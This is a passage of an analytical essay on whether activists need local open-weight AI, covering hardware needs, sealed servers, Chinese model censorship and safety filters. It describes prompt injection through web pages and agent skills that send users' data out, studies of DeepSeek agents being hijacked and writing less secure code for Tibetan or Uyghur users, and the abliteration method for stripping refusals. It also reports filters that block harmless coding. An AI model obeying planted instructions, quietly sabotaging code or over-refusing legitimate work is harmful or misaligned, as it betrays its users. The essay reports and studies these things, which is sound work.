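This is better evidence for Gladstein's access claim than his point about credit cards. The order singled out foreigners, who include most of the people HRF trains, and it took effect within hours. An activist in Caracas lost Fable 5 even though she had done nothing wrong and her own government was not involved. The interruption was short, and she still had other Claude models, but that would be little help if the interruption came in the week of an election.

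The episode also shows why identity checks could matter more in future. Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If the company had known every user's nationality, it could have cut off only people abroad, and it would have had fewer angry American customers pressing for the model's return.

### What closed models refuse to do

A company can also leave a user's account open but have the model refuse her request. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse help with violence, and its rules allow it to prohibit "illicit activity". That could cause problems for dissidents, because marching without a permit is illegal in many dictatorships. OpenAI doesn't explain in its April post which country's law applies.

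Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. In that instance, the closed model's limits worked against an authoritarian state. The refusals companies have described don't show a bias against protesters. Some Chinese open models, by contrast, censor political subjects.

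An activist is more likely to run into trouble with security work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It says the filter it added in June flags harmless coding and debugging even more often. Someone building a safer messaging app for organizers could trigger it while debugging the app. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, so she might still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

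None of this shows how often closed models refuse to write a lawful petition or plan a peaceful march. Researchers could find out fairly simply by sending the same requests about protests in several countries to ChatGPT, Claude and a few open models and counting the refusals. Such a count would help Gladstein's case for open weights, and the activists he works with could supply realistic requests.

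## Ways to run a model privately, and their limits

Anyone who wants to use a model without leaving a readable copy of their prompts with OpenAI or Anthropic has to run one elsewhere. Gladstein calls running open weights on the user's own machine "the only way", though he also accepted a sealed server in the July essay that the Human Rights Foundation reposted. Both can work, but running a model locally depends heavily on the user's computer.

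### How much computer a model needs

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. Each weight, also called a parameter, takes up a certain number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. This gives a simple estimate:

memory in bytes ≈ parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. People who run models at home usually round them to about 4 bits, a step called quantization. This cuts the memory needed to a quarter and makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes (GB), and one with a trillion needs about 500 GB.

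Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, mainly because developers store the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Tenten's *How to Run Kimi K2.5 Locally on Mac Studio M3 Ultra* gives roughly 600 GB for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters and is released at 4 bits. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the formula predicts 1,400 GB, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* reports about 1,560 GB. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi K3, recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips used in AI data centers.

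MindStudio describes a test that ran the model on less hardware: four Mac Studio computers, which cost around $16,000 each. A well-funded newsroom could conceivably spend $64,000 to keep one of the best open models in its own office, but a lone activist couldn't.

The table shows what fits on smaller machines. The phone entry comes from Android Authority, and the laptop figures come from *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a survey of what the most expensive MacBook Pro could run.

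| Machine | A model that fits | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Google's Gemini Nano 4 | About 4 billion | About 2 GB at 4 bits |
| Laptop with 24 to 32 GB | Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB |
| MacBook Pro with 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 81 GB |
| Four Mac Studios with 512 GB each | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB |

DeepSeek V4 Flash fits on a laptop only because a volunteer compressed it to an average of just over two bits per parameter. Many laptops have 8 or 16 GB of memory, which the operating system and a browser also use, and can't comfortably hold even the 27-billion-parameter model.

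Memory also limits speed, because the computer has to read every weight it uses from memory each time it writes a token. *The LLM Time Machine*, a set of benchmarks on a 128 GB MacBook Pro, measured 22 tokens a second for Qwen 3.6 27B. At that rate a thousand-word leaflet takes about a minute. Many newer models use only a few of their parameters for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. LLMCheck's *Local LLM Leaderboard for Mac* (2026) lists 118 tokens a second for a Qwen model that has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. This design speeds up a model but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, since the machine still has to hold all the parameters.

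Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that a top gaming graphics card, which can hold a model of this size, cost under $2,500. Hardware prices have risen since. Commenters quoted in Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026) argue that renting is now cheaper for anyone who doesn't use a model heavily every day. But activists who spend more to own a machine get privacy, and they can spread the cost by sharing it, as with HRF's $4,500 test setup.

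### How far behind the open models are

The usual estimate of the gap between the best open and closed models is about four months. Epoch AI got that figure in May 2026 from its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It had estimated three months the previous October. In September Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model could manage.

Four months is probably near the optimistic end of estimates for how far open models lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, they were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September, and six to seven months behind at hacking in October. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train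 a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will handle an activist's own work.

Closed models rose in the rankings during the autumn. On 1 September, the top four models in Mozilla's ranking, which came from the testing company Artificial Analysis, were closed and the next four were open. By mid-October all of the top eight were closed, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, which still put open models only a few months behind. The two rankings may differ in how they count versions of a model, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

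How much an activist would notice the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the task. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 points on command-line tasks, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. In professional knowledge work graded by experts, it trails Fable 5 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The difference is larger with very long texts. When asked to find several facts in a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. That could matter a great deal for the "organizational brain" Gladstein imagines for a group in Turkey, which would have to search years of meeting transcripts.

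These are all large models. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single graphics card scores 23 points below. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one gaming card could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

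A more recent comparison gives a similar result. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B in August 2026, about nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A commenter cited by Local Model Watch gives Qwen 153 points on Epoch's index and Opus 152. But the one-point lead means little, because the plausible range for Opus 4.5 alone ran from 147 to 157 in the table Epoch AI published in May.

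If the nine-month estimate is roughly right, a good laptop can now run a model comparable to those available in January, when HRF held its Austin hackathon. Models that run on phones are much further behind. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, from April 2026, did about as well on an old programming test as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released almost two years earlier.

### Whether a laptop can run an agent

Gladstein is probably right that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak for personal agents. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* draws no similar conclusion about models that run on laptops, for which the evidence is more mixed.

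Some people already run models on their own computers. *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good* describes using the Hermes harness with Qwen models on a gaming laptop for research. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for personal assistants such as OpenClaw and Hermes. Meta's own description, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, says the model can use tools and recover from failures without a network connection, but this reflects what Meta designed it to do, not the results of an independent test.

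In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports that a professional graphics card running Qwen paid for itself in two or three months at his small software company. He still can't trust the model unsupervised, because it sometimes repeats itself endlessly or makes things up, especially when he shrinks it to fit a consumer card. He wrote this in June, before Qwen 3.8 came out.

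Qwen 3.8 is better. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes ten days of using the model on a Mac Studio to summarize news feeds and file scanned documents, and calls it the first local model the writer trusted to do such chores alone. Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026) rates its programming between that of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models. It achieves this by thinking at great length before it acts, which Simon Willison also complained about in his blog post *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026). On a laptop that generates 22 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of thinking delays each step by more than seven minutes.

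A faster model may get less done. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, generates around 200 tokens a second on two older gaming graphics cards and beats Qwen 3.8 on most published programming tests. But Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that in the first independent trial on real programming work, the model read the code but didn't change any files.

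Agents also strain a small machine more than ordinary chats do, because the harness's instructions, the documents the agent opens and its search results all take up memory. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* found that on recent MacBook Pros, speed falls by 30% to 50% once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens, a length an agent can reach quickly.

So a laptop with enough memory can run an agent for limited jobs under supervision, but that agent isn't yet the tireless staff Gladstein promises. In AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), Ahmad Osman predicts that in about 18 months a single gaming card will run a model as good as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Small models have improved fast enough to make this believable, but an activist planning a campaign for next month can't rely on it.

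### How a sealed server works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets an activist use a much larger model than her laptop can hold. A typical request goes through these steps.

1. The server's processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts everything there with a key that never leaves the chip. The host's staff can start or stop the machine, but if they look at this memory they see only scrambled data. Recent AI chips from NVIDIA extend the protection to the chip that runs the model.

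2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded into the sealed part and signs it with a key that the chipmaker built in. Engineers call this signed proof an attestation. Changing one line of the software would change the fingerprint.

3. The sealed software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in the sealed memory and includes the public one in the signed proof.

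4. The activist's app checks the chipmaker's signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software the host has published. If they match, the app encrypts her prompt with the public key and sends it. Only the software in the sealed memory can decrypt it.

5. The model writes its answer inside the sealed memory, and the software encrypts it before it leaves.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who may read a conversation, but they still have a readable copy of it. The operator of a working TEE has nothing readable to hand over, even if a court orders it to. A court could order the operator to install different software that records prompts, but the software's fingerprint would then change and the app should refuse to connect.

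The proof identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless, so outsiders need to be able to read the published code and confirm that it produces the same fingerprint. If the app doesn't compare the fingerprint in the proof with the published one, the activist has to trust the company. Even if it does, she has to trust the chipmaker and the app itself, which sees her prompt before encrypting it.

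### Who offers sealed servers

Finite, HRF's partner, has offered a private mode on a sealed server since May. Several other services now work similarly, including some from very large companies.

| Service | Who runs it | What it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite's private mode | Finite, with HRF | An open model | Personal agents for activists |
| Maple | OpenSecret, a startup | Open models | General chat |
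| Confer | Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded Signal | Open models | General chat |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | Apple's own models | AI features on iPhones and Macs |
| Private AI Compute | Google | Gemini, a closed model | AI features on Google's phones |
| Private Processing | Meta | Meta's models | Features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries |

Apple protects privacy somewhat differently. It uses servers with its own chips, gives its staff no way to log in to a running server, and publishes the server software so that researchers can inspect it. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that can prove it runs software Apple has published.

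Finite and Maple come closest to what Gladstein wants. Finite is harder to secure because an agent's harness needs protection as well as its model, and in June the harness was still outside the protected environment. Maple has less to protect because it is a chat service and doesn't act on the user's behalf.

Google's service counts against Gladstein's "only way" claim. Gemini's weights are secret, yet Google built a system to run it so that its own engineers can't read the prompts. A closed model can therefore be private in the sense that matters most to a dissident. The same protection could appeal to a company with secret weights, because it would stop a data-center owner from copying them.

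But Google offers this for certain features on its phones, not for everything Gemini can do. A company that couldn't read prompts would also find it much harder to catch hackers. It could put a filter inside the sealed memory to block dangerous requests one at a time, but Anthropic also wants to compare many requests. To seal Claude, Anthropic would have to give up some of that comparison or find a way to do it inside the sealed memory.

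Open weights are therefore the only way to get a choice of private hosts. OpenSecret and Marlinspike could build their services without asking permission because they could download a model. If Google closed its sealed service, nobody else could offer a sealed Gemini unless Google allowed it. This supports what Gladstein wrote in July better than what he wrote in November.

### How well the seal holds

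Researchers have broken TEEs repeatedly. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from sealed environments on current Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker with these keys could forge the proof that a server is sealed, and an app would then trust an unsealed server. The researchers showed that the attack could also undermine the protection on NVIDIA's AI chips. A few weeks earlier, a group led by KU Leuven in Belgium had defeated TEEs on older Intel and AMD systems with a device costing about $50.

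Both attacks require physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD say their products aren't meant to withstand that. The seal would still be a barrier to a thief on the internet or an employee with a password and no key to the building, but the building's owner could get past it.

This is a fairly remote danger for an activist in Thailand whose sealed server is in Europe. The Thai police would have to get someone into the right data center and attach equipment to the right machine before her prompt arrived, since a well-designed service stores nothing readable afterwards. Members of the Technology Freedom Cooperative who worry about the American government have more reason for concern if their host is in the United States. Owning the hardware, as the cooperative does, makes sense for them because no outsider can then tamper with it unnoticed in a rented room.

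Network traffic can also leak information. Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching the encrypted connection could often tell from the size and timing of the pieces whether a conversation was about a chosen subject. They called the attack Whisper Leak. Several providers responded by adding random padding. Sealing the server's memory doesn't prevent the attack, because the observer doesn't need access to the server. Even with perfect padding, an internet provider can usually see when a customer connects to a private AI service.

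Running a model locally avoids both problems, because nobody else holds the machine and the answers never cross a network where an outsider could measure their timing.

### Where local AI leaks

Gladstein's claim that a dissident can run her assistant "with no fear of any information being leaked" is too strong, because her laptop may not be safe. If the police seize it while it's unlocked, they can read what she asked. An agent would expose more, because it has to remember her projects and contacts to be useful. Encrypting the disk helps when the laptop is switched off, unless the police can force her to reveal the password. Someone using a sealed service has the same problem if her phone is seized while it's logged in.

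Spyware is harder to notice, and if it records the screen or keyboard, it captures the protest plan before any model receives it. Open models may make such infections more common. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required one click from the victim. A dissident who installs every update promptly would still have been exposed for a while.

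A local model sends nothing out when it answers from its own weights, but when it searches the web, the search engine gets its queries. If a protester's agent looks up the march route, the nearest police station and the penalty for blocking a road, those queries reveal a good deal about her plan to the search company. Her messages also leave the machine when the agent sends them, though an encrypted app can protect them on the way.

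Hidden instructions are worse because they can make the agent work against its owner. A model receives her request and the text of a web page in the same form and can't reliably tell which to obey, so a page or an email can include a sentence telling the agent to send her files elsewhere. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in about 15% of the skills they examined. Skills are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. One told the agent to send data to a server controlled by the skill's author, without the user noticing.

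Neither running the model at home nor using a TEE stops this, because the data leaves through the agent's own internet access. Smaller models are probably also easier to fool, though that may vary by model. The safest arrangement is to use two assistants. She can use an agent with internet access for online tasks, without giving it anything sensitive, and share the plan only with a local model that has no network access. Only local AI makes the offline assistant possible, since she can turn off the Wi-Fi and keep working.

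She should also check that her "local" software runs the model on her own computer. Ollama is a popular program for doing this, but when Kimi K3 came out, iGeeksBlog found that Ollama offered it only through the cloud. A user who picked it without noticing this would have sent her prompts to someone else's server.

### Stopping a download

China's government has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so people there can't reach it without a workaround. This limits Gladstein's claim that "no one can stop you" from downloading a model from a site like Hugging Face. Chinese users get models from copies of the site and from ModelScope, a similar library run by Alibaba. They still have many open models to choose from, but a company under the government's authority decides what the main domestic library carries and can see who downloads what.

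The Human Rights Foundation reports in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #9* that Russian officials have proposed legislation that could block foreign services such as ChatGPT and Claude unless they run on state-controlled infrastructure. The newsletter describes a concern with services that send Russians' data abroad. A downloaded model doesn't do that, so it might escape such a law, though the government could also block Hugging Face.

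A government can also cut the connection entirely. Iran shut off nearly all of its internet access for about a week during the protests of November 2019. In a shutdown, people can't use ChatGPT or a sealed server, or download a model from abroad, but a model already on a laptop keeps working. Gladstein could have emphasized this more, because it is local AI's clearest advantage over every alternative.

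Even when a download is legal, an internet provider can normally see that a customer has connected to Hugging Face and received 15 GB, though not which model she chose. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the site from the provider, but some governments treat using one as suspicious. At ten megabits a second, a modest home connection, downloading 15 GB would take more than three hours, and downloading all of Kimi K3 would take two weeks.

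Governments have a much harder time stopping copies than downloads. Once one person has the file, she can put it on a memory card and give it to friends, who don't need an internet connection or a Hugging Face account. Recipients should still compare the file's fingerprint with the published one, in case someone altered the copy. So Gladstein is wrong that no one can stop a download, but he is close to right that no government can easily keep a popular model out of a country.

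### The dissident's choice

The woman in Gladstein's opening scene has one night to plan a march. If she already has a model on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, she should use that. She can turn off the Wi-Fi, describe the march and ask for a timetable, a list of volunteer jobs and the text of a leaflet. These tasks are mostly writing, so she doesn't need an agent, and a 27-billion-parameter model does them well enough. She can check the plan herself before sending it to people she trusts through an encrypted app.

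On an 8 GB laptop, she could run only a model similar to those that run on phones, which might tidy up the leaflet but wouldn't help much with the plan. A sealed service would give her a far better model within minutes. In Thailand or India, that is probably the best choice for most activists if the app checks the server's proof and they can pay for the service. Her internet provider may see that she is using it, but her government would find it very hard to read what she wrote. In Iran, she could lose access to the service that evening, along with the rest of the internet.

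She could still use ChatGPT or Claude for work she wouldn't mind the police reading, such as translating a published article. In Iran, though, she would have to go to a lot of trouble and take some risk to get around the companies' exclusion of users there, when a small local model could manage the translation.

Gladstein's scenario is hardest to carry out if she has no model yet. She would have to download one, which would take several hours, and learn to use it before the march in the morning. A friend with the file on a memory card could save her most of that time.

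## What it means that the best open models are Chinese

The model on that memory card would probably be Chinese. Alibaba makes Qwen, Moonshot AI makes Kimi and Z.ai makes GLM. These companies, like DeepSeek, must obey Chinese law. A critic of dictatorship who follows Gladstein's advice may therefore plan her protest with a tool that a dictatorship helped to shape. In one issue of its AI newsletter, the Human Rights Foundation notes that people with enough hardware can run a Z.ai model privately, but asks how risky it is to rely on a company operating under an authoritarian regime.

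China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, which is a good reason not to type a protest plan into DeepSeek's own app. Running a downloaded copy of the model at home removes that danger, because the copy has no connection of its own to its maker. But it may still refuse certain requests, slant certain answers or write worse code for certain people.

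### How much of the field is Chinese

In an October lecture at Harvard, Nathan Lambert showed a timeline of the important open models, and all four entries for 2026 are Chinese (*Open Language Models*, 2026). The best American open model has moved closer to the best Chinese one since the summer but is still behind. According to Glonce (2026), a daily digest of AI news, the researcher Sebastian Raschka in early December put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about 93 days behind the best closed model and Amazon's Ergo, the top American open model, about 177 days behind. By that measure, someone who uses open models but avoids Chinese ones gives up roughly three months of progress.

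Chinese models also lead in downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that they made up 41% of downloads from its site in the year to spring 2026. For popular new models in 2025, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* puts China's share of downloads at 44.2% and the United States' at 27.9%. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Chinese models had passed American ones by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads in March 2026. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for much of this. Zhang (2026), writing in the state-run Global Times, cites a Hugging Face count of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

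These numbers are weak evidence of which models run people's agents. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, notes that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known. Those are even smaller than the phone models that Gladstein considers too weak. Traffic on OpenRouter is better evidence because it measures use, and most of the busiest models there are Chinese. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek overtook Google there in weekly requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51 weeks in the lead.

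A model published by an American or Korean developer may also be built on a Chinese one. According to 腾讯科技, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Some of these were only conversions to a different file format or chip. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* that South Korean developers based 49.3% of the models they published on Hugging Face between January and August on Chinese models, up from 1.2% in 2023. An activist who wants to avoid Chinese models has to check what a model was built from as well as who published it.

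Opinions differ on why Chinese companies give models away. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which free and cheap models attract users, whose work on the models leads to improvements that attract more users. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026), argues that the companies do it because they are behind and few people would pay for second-best models from China. If Ball is right, a company that caught up might stop publishing its weights.

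Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from releasing open models. In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought people had overreacted, because open-source technology would get automatic approval. But the government could later start refusing approval, and dissidents abroad would have no say.

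### What Chinese rules ask of a model

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their AI from producing content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A technical standard specifies how to test for this before launch. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is tested on from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second.

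The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by having it refuse everything political and has to teach it acceptable answers. The standard also requires companies to sample each source of training data and drop it if more than 5% of the material is what China considers illegal or harmful.

These rules apply to services for the Chinese public, not to a file that an activist in Bangkok downloads. But training a large model is expensive, and a company that wants to sell at home and give away weights abroad has little reason to train two. The activist is therefore likely to get a model that its maker prepared for a Chinese test.

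### What a download leaves behind and what it carries along

A developer can comply in two ways. It can add a filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers, to its service. Users of DeepSeek's app have watched it start an answer about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and then erase the text. The filter stays on the company's servers, so people who run the weights elsewhere don't have it. The developer can also train the model to avoid the subject, and then every copy avoids it, whether it runs on a laptop or a sealed server.

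People who test a model through a website often confuse the model's own refusals with blocking by the service that hosts it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that eight Chinese models refused 18 of 23,736 attempts at purely financial questions. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned liquor company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Kimi K2.6 refused nothing, but the testers had reached it through an intermediary, so they couldn't tell whether Moonshot's own service would have blocked the questions. An activist who wants to know what her model will refuse has to test the copy she will use.

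Tests show that some of the censorship is in the weights themselves, so it remains when someone else runs the model. The American security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek R1, a model from January 2025, outside DeepSeek's own service and with no external filter. R1 refused about 45% of the time when asked to write software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It often worked out a complete plan in its reasoning and then declined to carry it out.

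### Refusals and distortions

In a study published in early 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. Those figures alone don't show whether the refusals came from training or from filters, and they cover only questions chosen for their sensitivity.

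On more ordinary material, Chinese models may refuse no more often overall than American ones. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that between July and September 2025, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time on Wikipedia articles in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. But the subjects DeepSeek refused included freedom of speech in China, liberalism in China and the persecution of intellectuals. An emulation of ChatGPT also flagged some articles about China, including one on the one-child policy, so sensitivity about the country isn't unique to Chinese models.

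To find the pattern behind the refusals, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests and changed only whether the place was China, a foreign country or fictional. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the place was China. The researchers then varied whether a request was for or against the government and whether it would help people act together. Whether it would help people act together had the larger effect. Chinese models were more likely to refuse such requests even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government.

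This resembles how Chinese internet censors have long worked. Earlier research found that they often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might lead to street protests. The models are clumsier, because they also refuse some criticism that wouldn't help anyone organize. The pattern is awkward for Gladstein because he wants activists to use AI to organize.

It also suggests that the problem is much worse for some of his activists than for others. As far as the model's training is concerned, a woman planning a march in Tehran is asking about a foreign country, but a woman planning one in Hong Kong is not. The woman in Hong Kong might get around this by describing a march in an invented city and adding the real street names afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to get around, so this has a fair chance of working, but it wouldn't help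 her write a truthful history of the 2019 protests.

The language she uses matters too. In the same study, models dodged the question without openly refusing in 23% of political answers in Chinese, against 2% in English. After an open refusal, she at least knows to look elsewhere. The researchers can't say whether regulation caused any of these differences, because models from different countries also differ in training data and design. They also couldn't separate the effects of filters from those of training, though the extra refusals about China appeared among open-weight models too.

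An answer that repeats official claims is harder to notice than a refusal. CAISI, the US government's AI standards center, tested for this in September 2025 by running downloaded weights on its own servers. Answers from DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as those from American models. When CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win, but Pan and Xu's results support the same conclusion.

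Together these studies suggest that a Venezuelan drafting a petition in Spanish has little to worry about, but a Uyghur or Hong Kong group working in Chinese shouldn't rely on an unedited Chinese model for anything about China.

### Insecure code for the wrong people

CrowdStrike's other finding may be more serious for activists, because they could easily miss the problem. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek R1 and added different descriptions of who the software was for. Some descriptions mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 wordings, for a total of 30,250 requests.

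Without any such description, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did, or about 68 programs out of 250 instead of 48. In a separate trial, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked but didn't check who was logged in, so strangers could have opened the members' data. A similar website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were less severe.

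This matters to the activists HRF trains, because many of them can't program and rely on an agent to write their apps. Someone making a membership app for Tibetan exiles would naturally tell the agent whom it was for. If the app then stored names without protecting them, she couldn't find the mistake by reading the code. Running the model at home would keep her prompts private, but the Chinese police could still get the list of members.

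This result should be read with caution. The 27.2% was one of the worst cases among many wordings, and with so many comparisons, the largest increase is probably partly due to chance. R1 was nearly two years old by December 2026, and the finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or the current Qwen models behave the same way. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Even R1's ordinary rate of 19% should worry anyone who releases unchecked code to the public.

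CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Party line may have taught it to associate certain words with something bad, and that this then affected its behavior in unrelated tasks. Nobody has confirmed that explanation, and CrowdStrike didn't conclude that DeepSeek had planned the behavior.

Deliberate sabotage is hard to rule out. Willison writes in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that without the training data, nobody can prove that a model won't put backdoors (hidden ways in) into the code it writes. The same is true of any model whose maker keeps the data secret, including Meta's and OpenAI's. Vague warnings about backdoors also deserve skepticism. In the post that Dellinger quotes, Ball observed that Washington could scare regulated companies away from Chinese models just by announcing that they may contain backdoors.

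In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack them as agents running the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

Activists can reduce the danger from bad code fairly easily. They can ask for "a membership app for a community group" without mentioning their cause, and have a model from a different maker look for flaws. A competent programmer should check the app before anyone enters real names, whichever model wrote the code.

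### Retraining the censorship away

Defenders of open weights can answer much of this well by pointing out that users can change the model. The edited DeepSeek that Stanley mentions is R1 1776, which Perplexity published in February 2025. Perplexity had experts identify about 300 subjects that the Chinese government censors, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 on factual answers. It reported that the edited model was about as good at reasoning and mathematics as the original. Microsoft released its own edited R1 two months later and said that it answered 99.3% of prompts on blocked subjects.

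Those results come from the companies' own tests, which mostly used the kind of question they had trained their models to answer. When a developer who calls himself xlr8harder asked R1 1776 to criticize the Chinese government, it still refused many of his requests in Chinese. The edited model would therefore be least reliable in the language a Hong Kong activist probably needs.

Hobbyists use a method called abliteration, which takes hours rather than weeks because the model doesn't have to learn anything new. They record the model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on requests it accepts, then compute the average difference between the two. This difference is a direction in the space of the model's activity, and they edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity along it. The edited model rarely refuses, though it may make more mistakes.

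Abliteration can't supply facts that the developer left out. If a model learned only the official account of Tiananmen, abliteration will make it give that account instead of refusing to answer. Abliteration also removes refusals that an activist might want to keep, such as when somebody else tries to use her agent for a crime. Retraining on factual answers is better for anyone who needs the truth about China, but it requires people who know which answers are false.

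In November 2025, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing combined editing with compression to make a version of R1 that was 55% smaller and, according to the company, nearly as capable. To check that the censorship was gone, it used about 25 questions and had GPT-5 judge the answers. That is a small test, and none of these editors has shown that a retrained model stops writing worse code for Tibetans.

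The best-documented edits are all to R1, which newer models have long overtaken. Retraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes far more hardware than retraining R1, and an editor must start again with each release. So activists can choose between a carefully corrected older model and a newer one that probably still reflects its maker's politics. This is only a partial solution, but it gives them more choice than users of a closed model have.

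### Models from elsewhere

Avoiding Chinese models got easier in the autumn of 2026. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged that new releases from Meta and the startup Reflection had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. Before those releases, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one.

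The table compares some of the alternatives. *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) and Lambert report the index scores, which come from Artificial Analysis. Reflection's own results for its model, Beam, are reported in *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026). Hugging Face published the results for Muse Glimmer.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 816 billion | 39 on the index, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3 |
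| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Not given | 38 on the index |
| Beam | Reflection, United States | 501 billion | 44.4 on a programming test, against 44.0 for GLM-5.2 and 61.0 for GLM-5.3 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, United States | 30 billion | 75.5 on a test of using tools, against 62.5 for Qwen 3.6 27B |
| Prelude | OpenEuroLLM, Europe | 9 billion | Fully open, but not yet trained to follow instructions |

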